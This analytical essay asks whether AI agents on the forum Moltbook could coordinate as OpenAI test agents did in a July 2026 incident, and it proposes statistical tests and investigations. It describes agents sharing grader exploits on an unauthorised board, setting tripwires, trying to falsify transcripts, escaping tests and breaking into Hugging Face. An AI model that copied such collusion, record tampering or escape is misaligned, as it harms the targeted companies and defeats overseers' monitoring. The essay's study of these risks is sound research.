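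The shared obstacle was probably at least as important. An agent that discovered something about the grader lost nothing by sharing it, because the agents weren't competing for a limited number of passes. If passing had depended on beating the others, agents might have filled the board with false leads. The incident is therefore strong evidence about agents whose interests coincide, but weak evidence about agents whose owners want different things.

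Training is the hardest of these conditions to assess. OpenAI has closed off access to the internal model, and outside researchers never got to rerun the test with solvable tasks, mixed models or an agent trained only to work alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behaviour wasn't confined to one experimental model. But OpenAI trains its frontier models to work with other agents too, and the few dozen Sol agents in the attack joined a group that other agents had already built.

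When OpenAI reran part of the test with the instructions and software it uses for its products, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. But one agent is enough to start a group like this one. Suppose 1% of agents would start a board without these safeguards, and 0.01% would with them. Among 20,000 guarded agents, there would still be an 86% chance that at least one did. Whether the board then grew would depend on how the other guarded agents responded to finding it.

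## Do the arguments for carry-over to more dangerous settings hold?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the agents on Moltbook both read and wrote to shared boards, but only the first group broke into a company. Nobody has seen agents on a public forum become a group like that, so any link between the two rests on argument. Sceptics argue that Moltbook's agents were imitating fiction, and that a public crowd has too little in common with OpenAI's test agents. People who are more worried argue that such a large crowd must include some agents that collude, and that better models will do what these agents only talked about.

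### Playing a part

Willison thought the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data. This explains where their words came from, but it is reassuring only if agents don't also do what the characters they play would do.

Scott Alexander set out the case that the posts are imitation in *Best Of Moltbook*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten two days after the site launched. He argued that language models should be unusually good at sounding like Reddit users because Reddit is a major source of their training data, and that bots had already done this years earlier. When he sent his own agent to the site, its comments resembled those of the other agents. The one advance he saw was that the agents were "playing themselves", since each wrote as what it actually was, an AI agent with a particular job and owner. *Welcome to Moltbook*, a response to Alexander, is more dismissive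 and calls the posts "imitative and performative".

Sceptics often add that people were behind the posts. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes *MIT Technology Review*'s judgement that even the posts bots wrote were "more puppetry than autonomy". This is a separate complaint from the first, and the two partly conflict. A post that a person dictated reveals nothing about what language models do, but if the owner only told the agent to "go viral", the post does reveal something, even if every phrase in it comes from old forum threads.

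Alexander answered the imitation argument three days later in *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*. He imagines a man playing a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair, who always asks what a real barbarian would do. He plays the part so faithfully that he gathers a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. By then it makes no difference to the town that he is acting. Alexander therefore asks whether posts have real causes and real effects. For example, he asks whether an agent that complains about a cryptocurrency project is working on one, and whether it avoids such projects afterwards. He also asks whether the owners of agents that follow a religion forbidding tool use on the Sabbath find that work stops one day a week.

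The talk of secret communication had effects, but mostly through people. Karpathy shared a post calling for private spaces where humans couldn't watch, but Business Today (2026) reports that a human posing as a bot wrote it. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, several other posts about private channels seem to have promoted commercial services. The agent eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, and its owner had built an app for that. Alexander thought the campaign looked more like excessive loyalty to the owner than rebellion.

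Still, the app worked, so agents did have a private channel. eudaemon_0 wrote that it had learned more about *ikhlas*, an Islamic term for sincerity, in a private conversation with AI-Noon, and it then brought the word up everywhere. Alexander guesses that the app kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, one agent changed another's behaviour out of public view, though the only effect was to make eudaemon_0 repetitive.

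The talk of revolt is harder to connect with action. An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed that agents strike on 1 March by switching to open-source models for 24 hours. Two others had offered to join when Alexander wrote. He thought even a small strike would be the kind of real effect he was looking for. However, owners choose which model an agent runs on, so an agent could take part only by changing its own settings or persuading its owner.

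Agents did act on some more mundane proposals. One offered about a dollar in cryptocurrency to any agent that reviewed its owner's product and posted about it, and at least one agent seems to have done the work and collected the money. Alexander believed agents could have done this without help.

A post describing an action is weak evidence that the action happened. One agent thanked another for a workflow that had ended its habit of debating software design for weeks, but no agent on the site could have spent weeks on anything by then. *Moltbook Data Repository*, a public archive of the site's content, warns that the models invented a large share of the stories, possibly most. But some doubtful stories have been confirmed. When an agent named Emma described helping someone the previous year, other agents doubted it, but Alexander found a matching Reddit comment from eight months earlier.

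The imitation argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a manifesto as a statement of what an agent will do. It doesn't show that agents are harmless, because imitation can have real effects. Alexander points out that a chatbot asked for a pasta recipe is playing a helpful assistant, but the recipe still works. The July agents used words like HOLD and VETO, probably taken from human teams, while breaking into a real company. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay on AI catastrophe, finds little evidence that those agents acted of their own volition, but doesn't treat this as a reason to stop worrying.

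The disagreement then depends on whether a model would stop playing a role once the role required real harm. Alexander suggests that agents may drop the role when a plot becomes practical, because their training holds them back. But he also suggests that a forum for lobster-themed agents may be so unlike the conversations used in training that the training no longer works there. The July incident can't settle this, because those agents were trying to pass a test, not playing rebels.

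### Three million agents

Another argument is based on the number of agents. Moltbook claims to have nearly three million, and tools for private messaging exist. If models also have goals that give them a reason to use such tools, the argument goes, it would be surprising if no agents were colluding in secret.

The expected number of cases is the number of agents multiplied by the rate at which agents collude. Most registered accounts never wrote anything, so the roughly 185,000 agents that have posted or commented are a better starting point. If their choices are independent, the results are as follows:

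| Share of agents that collude | Expected cases among 185,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 18.5 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.85 | 84% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.185 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0185 | 1.8% |

Nobody knows which rate in the table is right, and the rates differ by a factor of a thousand. Counting all 2.8 million registered accounts would multiply the expected cases by only about 15. The argument seems to rest on the large number of accounts, but its conclusion depends on the tiny, unknown rate.

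Collusion also takes at least two agents. In the nine days that Zhang and colleagues studied, there were about 145,000 pairs in which one agent had commented on the other. Suppose 1 agent in 10,000 is willing to collude and agents meet at random. The chance that both agents in a pair are willing is then 1 in 100 million, so we would expect about 0.0015 such pairs. We would expect many more if willing agents looked for one another, as agents did in July when they searched for help. But the argument would then depend on how well agents can search, and a larger crowd could even make searching harder.

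Campbell and Knight, of the data company Scale AI, argue that risk grows geometrically with interactions rather than in proportion to the number of agents. The number of possible pairs does grow roughly with the square of the number of agents, and the 27,269 agents in Zhang's data could form about 372 million pairs. But only about one in 2,600 of those pairs had any recorded contact, because each agent reads and answers a limited number of posts. Ten times as many agents would therefore not give each agent ten times as many contacts.

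Independence is a doubtful assumption too, since the agents share a handful of models. In the extreme case, every agent runs on one model, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a hidden tendency to collude. The expected number of colluding agents is still 18.5, but there is a 99.99% chance that none colludes and a 0.01% chance that all 185,000 do. Sharing a model can therefore lower the chance of any collusion while raising the chance of widespread collusion.

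Shared ownership of agents matters less. Li's early data suggest about three active agents per owner. If each owner's agents always acted alike, there would be about 62,000 independent groups instead of 185,000 independent agents. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one case would still be 99.8%.

The same arithmetic limits how much comfort an unsuccessful search can provide. Suppose researchers thoroughly checked 10,000 agents picked at random and found no collusion. The highest rate *r* that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies:

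(1 − r)^10,000 = 0.05

This gives a rate of about 3 in 10,000, so as many as 55 of the 185,000 agents could still be colluding. If the check recognised only half of the real cases, the limit would rise to about 110. A search of public posts would set no limit on collusion that leaves no trace in them.

So the number of agents doesn't make hidden collusion probable. The number matters more when one agent's discovery helps all the others, because a larger group is likely to find an opening sooner, even if most of its members find nothing. A single agent discovered the first way into Hugging Face, and hundreds then used what it had found.

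### The same forum with better models

Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet" and blamed the agents' limited ability. They founded religions, governments and political movements, then abandoned nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had a time horizon of about four hours, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Four hours is long enough for a person to write a manifesto, but not to build a movement. Alexander expected time horizons to double every five months, and thought Moltbook might gradually turn from fake to real as they grew.

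Some people who dismissed the famous posts accept this argument. Harlan Stewart, who had traced viral screenshots to marketing accounts, told reporters that agents acting autonomously were "not science fiction", according to Fortune (2026). He added that AI companies openly aim to build agents that can do anything a person can, but better. *The First AI Social Network Is a Warning Shot* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes the site as mostly role-play "this time", but says the same agents can already shop and send email.

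The argument about time horizons applies better to organising the planned strike than to taking part in it. If organising a strike took a full working month, about 160 hours, the horizon would have to double a little more than five times, which would take just over two years at Alexander's rate. But a horizon measures hours of work, and an agent taking part only has to remember the date. Even a model with a four-hour horizon could do that with a note in its heartbeat checklist.

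Memory was a weakness. The second most popular post in Moltbook's first days came from an agent that described its forgetting as embarrassing and had registered a duplicate account because it no longer remembered the first. Better memory might help such agents more than a longer time horizon would. Alexander also acknowledges that the time horizon is measured on programming tasks and that people disagree about how far it applies to anything else.

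Zerhoudi and colleagues argue instead that the conversations were empty because the agents had no genuine goals, no reward for taking part and no memory that lasted between sessions, and did whatever was on the checklist. The claim about memory is too strong, since OpenClaw agents can keep notes in files. But if the rest is right, a better model given the same checklist would write better comments and still have no reason to organise.

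Developers released stronger models throughout 2026, and owners could connect their Moltbook agents to them, yet weekly activity on the site fell to less than a tenth of its peak. This suggests that better models weren't making the forum more active. The evidence is rough, however, because owners may have lost interest for reasons unrelated to what the agents could do, and many may never have changed models.

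Greater ability generally helped in Anthropic's experiments, where the agents had a task. This makes the capability argument plausible for groups that already have a reason to work together. It is incomplete for a forum whose members have no such reason, because greater ability alone doesn't give them one.

Training might carry behaviour from a forum into more dangerous settings. In Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks what would happen if someone filtered Moltbook for rich discussions and solved problems and trained new models on them, and what those models would do when they returned to the site. They would have practised working with other agents and been rewarded for it in training. Something similar had already happened at OpenAI, whose internal model was in training while agents used the first unofficial boards. This is a believable path from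 a forum to a group like the one in July, but it requires a developer to choose to train on the forum.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his argument on the July agents rather than on Moltbook. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a lasting network of hijacked computers. His warning is about a swarm that behaves just as badly as the July agents, but the evidence is mixed on whether behaviour will improve as agents become more capable. Mythos 5 agents ended nearly all of their conflicts in a truce, while OpenAI's persistent and capable internal model was responsible for most of the July attack.

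### One owner or many

Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming game, describes the July agents as "one population with one owner" in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026). Sceptics can use this description to argue that agents organise when they face the same problem and can easily use one another's work. One developer's agents in one test meet both conditions, but assistants belonging to thousands of strangers meet neither. If so, the danger would lie inside AI companies, and a public forum would be a poor place to look for it.

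In an earlier essay, *AI: the swarm is here*, Baronchelli lists what the July agents needed: an objective, useful abilities, an environment with openings to exploit, and a way to share information. Moltbook had a way to share information and security holes to exploit, and its agents had some useful abilities. They most clearly lacked a common objective.

The settings also differ in other ways:

| | Moltbook | Anthropic's task experiments | The July 2026 board |
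|---|---|---|---|
| Common aim | None; owners want different things | Usually one joint task; rival aims in some tests | Separate tasks, but the same imagined check by the grader |
| Shared model | A handful of models on the same software | Usually copies of one Claude model | About 95% of attackers on one internal model |
| Feedback on success | Votes and comments, often unrelated to quality | Program behaviour, reviews and test results | Immediate for break-ins; none from the grader |
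| Memory | Owners' files, and posts that new ones soon bury | Forum and shared files during a run | Notes that outlasted the agents that wrote them |
| Tools | Varies by owner; often email and web access | Virtual machines and code repositories | Hacking tools and, after the escape, the internet |
| Human steering | Unknown, from none to dictated posts | Researchers set tasks, then left agents alone | OpenAI set tasks; nobody directed the board |
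| Outcome | Much talk, few sustained exchanges | Many software flaws found; poor games; some sabotage | Division of labour and an attack on a company |

The three settings in the table differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Other evidence helps with some of the differences, and it is strongest for a common aim, because copies of Claude cooperated when they shared a task and sabotaged one another when their tasks conflicted.

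Feedback probably mattered as well. In the July incident, agents could see at once whether a way into a computer worked, and they made fast progress with break-ins. But they got no feedback on whether the grader checked for cheating, and they held the same false belief about it for days. On Moltbook, a good idea and a nonsense post might both receive a template comment within a minute.

Lasting messages can't explain the difference by themselves, because Moltbook keeps its posts too. The July notes were more useful because their readers had the same problem as their writers. Their value therefore depended on the common aim, so we can't measure the effect of lasting messages separately. We can't isolate the effect of the shared model either, because OpenAI had also trained the agents that ran on it to collaborate. Either the similarity or the training could have made them work together so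 readily.

The tools are even harder to compare, because what Moltbook's agents did on their owners' computers mostly can't be seen. Human steering could have skewed the comparison in either direction, since it filled the forum with posts that agents wouldn't have chosen to write, but owners also supplied some of the few lasting projects. The July board is also subject to a selection effect, because it became famous when its members attacked a company, and boards where agents achieved nothing would attract much less attention.

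The argument from setting is therefore right that Moltbook and the July board are poor substitutes for each other, but it goes too far if it rests on the idea that agents with different owners can't have a common aim. Rival sellers want different customers, but they all gain from high prices. Anthropic's sellers competed but still agreed on minimum prices, although they ran on Anthropic's models. The German petrol stations that adopted pricing software had many owners, and their margins rose too. Agents with different owners might likewise share an interest in getting round a website's limit on automated visitors.

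Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that people can use AIs from different companies to check one another. This would help where different models make different mistakes and have no reason to protect each other. But someone also has to receive the warning, and even the July agents that refused to join the attack didn't try to tell a human.

A crowd of agents with many owners is also harder to switch off, and in that respect more dangerous. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* notes that the July agents' model never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have cut the power as a last resort. Moltbook's agents run on thousands of people's machines. Many use language models from a few companies, which could refuse to serve them, but an agent using an open-weight model on its owner's computer would keep running.

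### The harbour and the boats

In the *Noema* essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that safety depends on the environment agents share as well as on each agent. They imagine that 100 fishing boats leave harbour and hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety boats turn back and catch nothing, while the other ten carry on and return with a full catch. They then ask how many captains will turn back the next time.

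They use the term "unruly swarms" for groups of agents whose behaviour would remain unpredictable even if each agent were made safe separately. They give two reasons to expect such groups: well-behaved agents may still produce a bad result together, and no open environment will contain only well-behaved agents. They also argue that agents do not yet have anything comparable to the laws, reputations and customs that reward people for restraint, at least some of the time.

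An example shows what they mean by the environment. Suppose a catch is worth 1,000 and a patrol stops one in five boats that ignore a warning. A fine of 3,000 costs such a boat 600 on average, so ignoring the warning still pays. A fine of 6,000 costs it 1,200 on average, so a captain who cares only about money will turn back. Changing the harbour's rules can therefore change what the same captains do.

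Experiments with agents support this. Ye and Steinhardt's badly trained agents reported honestly most of the time only at the lake, where overfishing by others left them fewer fish. Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue because they benefited from asking more often.

The boats illustrate a different danger from the July attack. This danger doesn't require the ten captains to cooperate or even know about one another, so evidence that Moltbook's agents rarely talk to each other doesn't rebut Bariach and Law's argument. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, similarly expects that harm may come from many agents that each pose little risk and become dangerous only in aggregate, over time. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* compares rules for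 testing one model at a time to inspecting individual banks while ignoring the financial system.

The comparison with captains is weak in one respect. A captain who comes home with an empty hold may decide to ignore the next warning, but an AI agent doesn't automatically change when a less scrupulous agent does better. Its owner might replace it with a more aggressive one, its developer might train the next model differently, or the agent might read about its rival's success and copy it. Only the copying happens between agents. Much of the pressure that Bariach and Law describe would therefore come from people choosing more successful agents, and it would exist even if the agents never met on a forum.

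The individual model also matters a great deal, as Bariach and Law accept. Even in a better environment, it would be unwise to fill a platform with the models that leaked most of the tokens in AE Studio's tests.

Other researchers have suggested features of a safer environment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, including better ways for agents to make agreements and ways to trace an agent's actions to a responsible person. Tracing would have been useful on early Moltbook, where strangers could post as any agent. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect a large economy of AI agents to arise unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They recommend designing its markets deliberately.

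Moltbook is more centrally controlled than the setting Bariach and Law describe, because its operator can change thousands of agents' behaviour by rewriting the instructions they fetch. An operator with that much control could quickly make a platform safer or more dangerous. Agents that interact across the open internet have no single operator with that power.

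## What evidence from platforms would decide the question?

Most of what agents have posted on Moltbook is consistent with both sides of the dispute. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, offers two interpretations of its measurements. Either the agents were producing a thin imitation of human behaviour online, or their social behaviour takes forms very unlike human conversation. More data of the same kind won't settle this, because both interpretations predict it about equally well.

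An observation favours one view over another only to the extent that it is more likely if that view is true. Suppose the choice is between coordination, in which agents with different owners adjust to one another to reach joint results, and imitation, in which their posts come from training data, instructions and people. The rule for changing one's mind is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation under coordination ÷ chance under imitation)

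Agents with different owners completing a task together that none could do alone would be stronger evidence of coordination than agents discussing a secret language. Stories about AI are full of secret languages, so agents that were only imitating those stories would be likely to discuss them too. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of seeing such talk is 0.9 if the agents are coordinating and 0.8 if they are imitating. Someone who started at even odds would then raise their belief in coordination only to about 53%. If the chances of seeing the joint task are 0.6 and 0.1, seeing it would raise that person's belief from even odds to about 86%, and a sceptic's from 10% to 40%.

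Weak evidence also adds up more slowly than it seems to. Ten independent observations as strong as the secret-language talk would raise belief from 50% to 76%. But ten posts about secret languages aren't independent if the agents read one another's posts or the same instructions, so together they may provide little more evidence than one.

A search that finds no joint task is also evidence. If investigators would certainly have noticed one, the chance of finding none is 0.4 if the agents' behaviour foreshadows dangerous coordination and 0.9 if it doesn't, so finding none lowers belief that it does from 50% to 31%. Belief falls less if the search could have missed a joint task.

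Alarming actions need the same treatment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly did harm, because researchers who investigated such cases have mostly found benign explanations.

### Plans that agents carry out

If agents are only imitating, one that announces a plan will usually not act on it. It would therefore be evidence of more than imitation if agents that agreed to a plan carried it out more often than similar agents that never saw it. Researchers could collect proposals that name a date and an action that would leave a public trace, such as a payment or a change to a program's code, then check after that date which agents in each group had acted.

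So far, people have mostly checked individual cases by hand, as Alexander did with the agent that seems to have reviewed a product for a dollar. The strike planned for 1 March would have been a poor test, because outsiders can't see which model an agent runs on.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, found 10,323 cases on Moltbook in which a phrase from one agent's post turned up in other agents' posts. They labelled six of these as behavioural, but they based the label on keywords in the category of the community where the phrase first appeared, so six is not a count of plans that agents carried out.

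### Results that agents couldn't reach alone

Ten agents working separately will usually find more than a single agent will. A fair test of the effect of contact between agents therefore has to compare the group with the pooled results of separate agents given the same budget as the group.

Yee and Koh's comparison on Moltbook falls short of this. They report the same 164 collaborative threads as Yee and Sharma. A thread qualified if at least three agents wrote five or more comments over at least 30 minutes, with at least one technical keyword. Yee and Koh compared each thread with up to five single-agent threads of nearly the same length from the same community. The collaborative threads scored lower, which Yee and Koh describe as severe coordination overhead, while Ruan sees nascent cooperation in the same threads. The comparison only weakly supports either reading, because the threads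 involved different agents and different problems.

The agents in the July incident are a better example. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents using the message board together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't study what the grader did next. Agents got round this by setting tripwires that sent information about the grader to the board after they had stopped, when only agents still running could use it. But all of these agents had the same owner.

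### Division of labour and sacrifice

If agents have divided up a task and some are removed, the others should notice and take over the missing work. A crowd of identical agents that all do everything would also keep working after losing some, so researchers need to establish that the agents had different roles before removing any.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. A group can achieve more when each member contributes something different, but losing one member can then disrupt it. Overlap between members makes a group harder to disrupt. To recover from losses, a group of specialised members would have to retrain those who remain or recruit new ones, and there is little reason to expect this from agents that are only imitating.

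Yee and Koh sorted 90,704 Moltbook agents into clusters, with 93.5% in a barely active periphery, 66 "hubs" and 11 "super-connectors". The labels describe an agent's position in the network of replies, so a spam account could be a hub without doing a job for anyone. Moltbook's shutdown in early February was an accidental test of what happens when members disappear. Li found that about three-quarters of the agents first classed as autonomous were missing from the later data. Researchers could use the public posts to check whether other agents took over what the missing ones had been doing.

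On the July board, the founder handed its projects to a successor, so some work outlasted the agent that began it. The collapse of 12 July doesn't show whether the group could have reorganised without its coordinators, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time.

Sacrifice is hard to explain as imitation, provided the agent really loses something. Feng and colleagues found that Moltbook's agents tend to leave arguments instead of escalating them. But an agent loses nothing by leaving, and its owner pays for much of what it does on the forum. A better measure would be whether an agent neglects its own owner's task to help a stranger's agent.

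The July volunteers came closest to this. Some tried to disable the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would load. If it didn't, the volunteer couldn't restore the original and would almost certainly fail. Many volunteers already expected to fail, so researchers should offer the same choice to agents with good, middling and poor chances of passing. They should also offer it to agents with no group to benefit, because some agents may comply with any request.

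### Local rules and private channels

A rule belongs to a community, and not just to a model, if members still follow it after switching models. Researchers could test this by moving half the agents in a community to another model, leaving their instructions unchanged, and checking whether those agents still follow the rule. The archive that Yee and Koh used doesn't record which model each agent runs on, so it can't provide this evidence.

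Moltbook may also have few local rules to test. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions and that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile.

Studies disagree about whether the agents learn from one another's approval. Unlike Feng and his co-authors, researchers from the University of Maryland and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence found that upvotes and comments had no measurable effect on agents' behaviour, as The Decoder reports.

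*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) suggests that apparent social learning may be a short-term response to whatever text an agent has just read. If so, a rule could last because it is visible on the page, even if no agent remembers it. An agent with a new model would then pick it up by reading. Hiding older posts from some agents would show whether those agents still follow the rule.

Agents would probably talk about private channels under either view, but if they are only imitating, there is less reason to expect them to move to one and keep using it without being asked. An agent may move for a harmless reason, such as keeping its owner's passwords off a public forum. The evidence would be much stronger if an agent moved, denied it when its owner asked, and then acted in step with the agents it had met there. Detecting this would require logs from the owners' computers.

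The known cases fall short of that. The messaging app that eudaemon_0 promoted was its owner's product. OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised board, but they wrote in abbreviated English that the investigators could read. They also tried to falsify the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in falsifying their chain of thought, even though a grader with the full transcript would have seen both.

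### A formal test for coordination

All these observations require a way to distinguish agents that adjust to one another from agents that respond to the same input. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a statistical test for this, based on how well agents' current actions predict what happens next.

The test uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin flip gives one bit. Suppose agents A and B each answer yes or no in every round. The information that their current answers give about their next pair of answers has four parts:

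total = shared + only in A + only in B + synergy

Either agent's answer reveals the shared part, but only both answers together reveal the synergy. Researchers can measure how much A's answer reveals alone, how much B's reveals alone and how much the two reveal together. Three measurements are not enough to determine four unknowns, so researchers need an extra rule. One common rule sets the shared part equal to the smaller of the amounts that A's and B's answers reveal alone. The table applies this rule to three invented pairs, with amounts in bits.

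| How the agents choose their next answers | A alone | B alone | Both | Shared | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes only if their current answers differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both follow the same schedule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each repeats its own answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first pair, one answer alone doesn't help predict the next round, but the two together determine it. In the second pair, either answer alone is enough to predict the next round, as we would expect with correlated behaviour. The rule fails on the third pair. These agents never interact, yet the rule assigns them one bit of synergy because it treats equal amounts of information as the same information.

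Riedl therefore compares the real scores with scores from altered records. One alteration shifts the agents' records in time, so each record still shows that agent's habits but no longer lines up with the others. Two agents that only repeat themselves would score about the same before and after the shift, so their false synergy wouldn't count as evidence of coordination.

The main experiment used groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1. Each agent named a number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

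Suppose ten agents' numbers must add up to 250, and every agent says 30. The total is 300, which is too high. If they all drop to 20, the total is 200, which is too low, and identical agents can swing back and forth like this indefinitely. The agents need to act differently in ways that fit together, such as five staying at 30 while the other five drop to 20, which hits the target.

Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a character description, and 200 in which agents were also told to think about what the others might do. Synergy was above its comparison level in all three conditions. The current guesses of three agents, taken together, predicted the group's next error only in the third condition. Agents in that condition also differed from one another most consistently.

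Yet success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor shared information alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Three other models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

The test can't reliably identify coordination in a single group. About 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Riedl also acknowledges that the study used only one task and that some of its measures cover only pairs of agents. Riedl and Rosas say a full breakdown is impractical with six or more agents.

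The test would be difficult to apply to Moltbook, because most agents there have posted fewer than five times and there is no common score to predict. It could also miss some dangerous coordination, such as sellers keeping prices high by all charging exactly the same amount. Each price would provide the same information, so the test would count it as shared information rather than coordination.

### An experiment with predictions on record

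An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the factor behind each one independently. Researchers would create many closed populations of agents and give each agent its own simulated owner, files and errands. The populations would differ in whether their agents run on one model or several, whether they share a goal (such as a job for which each agent holds one piece) or have only their owners' errands, and whether they can communicate. Testing 20 populations of 50 agents for each of the eight combinations would take 8,000 agents.

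Agents that have no contact with each other should still have a busy forum to read, because reading posts could change how they behave even if nobody replies to them. Researchers could show these agents a recording of the forum from a matched population, so that the agents' own posts would not affect what they read later. If they did as well as agents with a live forum, the improvement would come from reading the posts rather than from agents adjusting to each other.

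Every population should also face a situation that rewards joint action, such as a web service that limits how many requests each agent can make. If agents with different models, different owners and no common goal organised to get round the limit, that would be strong evidence for the worried side. If they organised only when they had a common goal, sceptics could more reasonably argue that the July incident is weak evidence about public forums. Partway through, the researchers could remove a fifth of the agents and switch the models of others to see whether jobs and rules survive.

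Both sides should record their predictions before the experiment starts. Suppose sceptics predict that 15% of the mixed populations with contact but no common goal will get round the limit, and the worried side predicts 40%. If 8 of the 20 do so, the result is about 39 times as likely on the worried side's prediction, and someone who began with even odds should now give that prediction about a 97% chance of being the right one of the two. If only 3 do, the result favours the sceptics by about 20 to 1. A result of 5 would hardly change anyone's mind. These figures are invented too, but agreeing on real ones beforehand would stop either side from claiming that any result supports it.

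The operator of a live platform could run a simpler version by hiding some agents' posts from a random selection of other agents. Researchers have run similar experiments on sites for people. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and others in which a single randomly assigned upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Either kind of experiment would need repeating, because a result for one generation of models may not apply to the next.

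### Why the evidence is hard to get

Doubt about who wrote a post weakens even the best observation. In the joint-task example, the chances of success were 0.6 and 0.1. If there is a 30% chance that people would stage a success when agents didn't produce one, the chances of seeing it become 0.72 and 0.37, and belief rises from 50% to only 66% instead of 86%. Li's timing method can't remove this doubt, because a regular schedule doesn't show who chose the subject. The Network Contagion Research Institute, whose study of about 47,000 early posts Li cites, called their authorship "fundamentally ambiguous". Agent software could help by attaching to each post a signed record of whether a heartbeat or a message from the owner triggered it.

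Much of the remaining evidence is private. Zerhoudi's team has published its collection of posts and comments, but the collection doesn't include agents' direct messages. Meta, which owns Moltbook, could in principle record which pages each agent fetches, since the requests go to the site's servers. But Meta couldn't see what an agent then did on its owner's computer, so a full study would also need owners to agree to share their logs.

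Agents may also behave differently if they expect someone to be watching. At least 20% of the July agents in the investigators' collection were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, because they expected an automated grader to read them. Moltbook's agents post on a site that anyone can read, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence about what they would do in private. Researchers could test this by telling only some agents that people will read their messages. In a post on 6 October 2026, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security and protect them accordingly.

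### Proposals for independent investigation

On 28 July 2026, METR set out how outsiders could investigate such incidents, about a month before METR and Redwood staff published their findings on the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

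METR's questions include whether the agents deceived people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

Answering these questions would require extensive access. METR asks that researchers be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the deepest investigations, it suggests retraining the models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The August investigators had only part of this access.

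Companies have granted some of this access before, though voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. According to The Decoder, the report covers 44 incidents, including cases in which agents escaped test environments or hid what they had done.

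In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They propose a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and that could work with groups such as METR. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a separate House bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Such audits might find weaknesses before an incident, but they wouldn't necessarily show how a group of agents formed.

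These proposals mostly concern model developers. On a public platform, a developer's records cover only the agents that run on its models, and different parties hold the records of posts, direct messages and agents' actions. Anyone investigating suspected collusion on Moltbook would need to get records from Meta, several model providers and the owners of the agents involved before any of those records were deleted.
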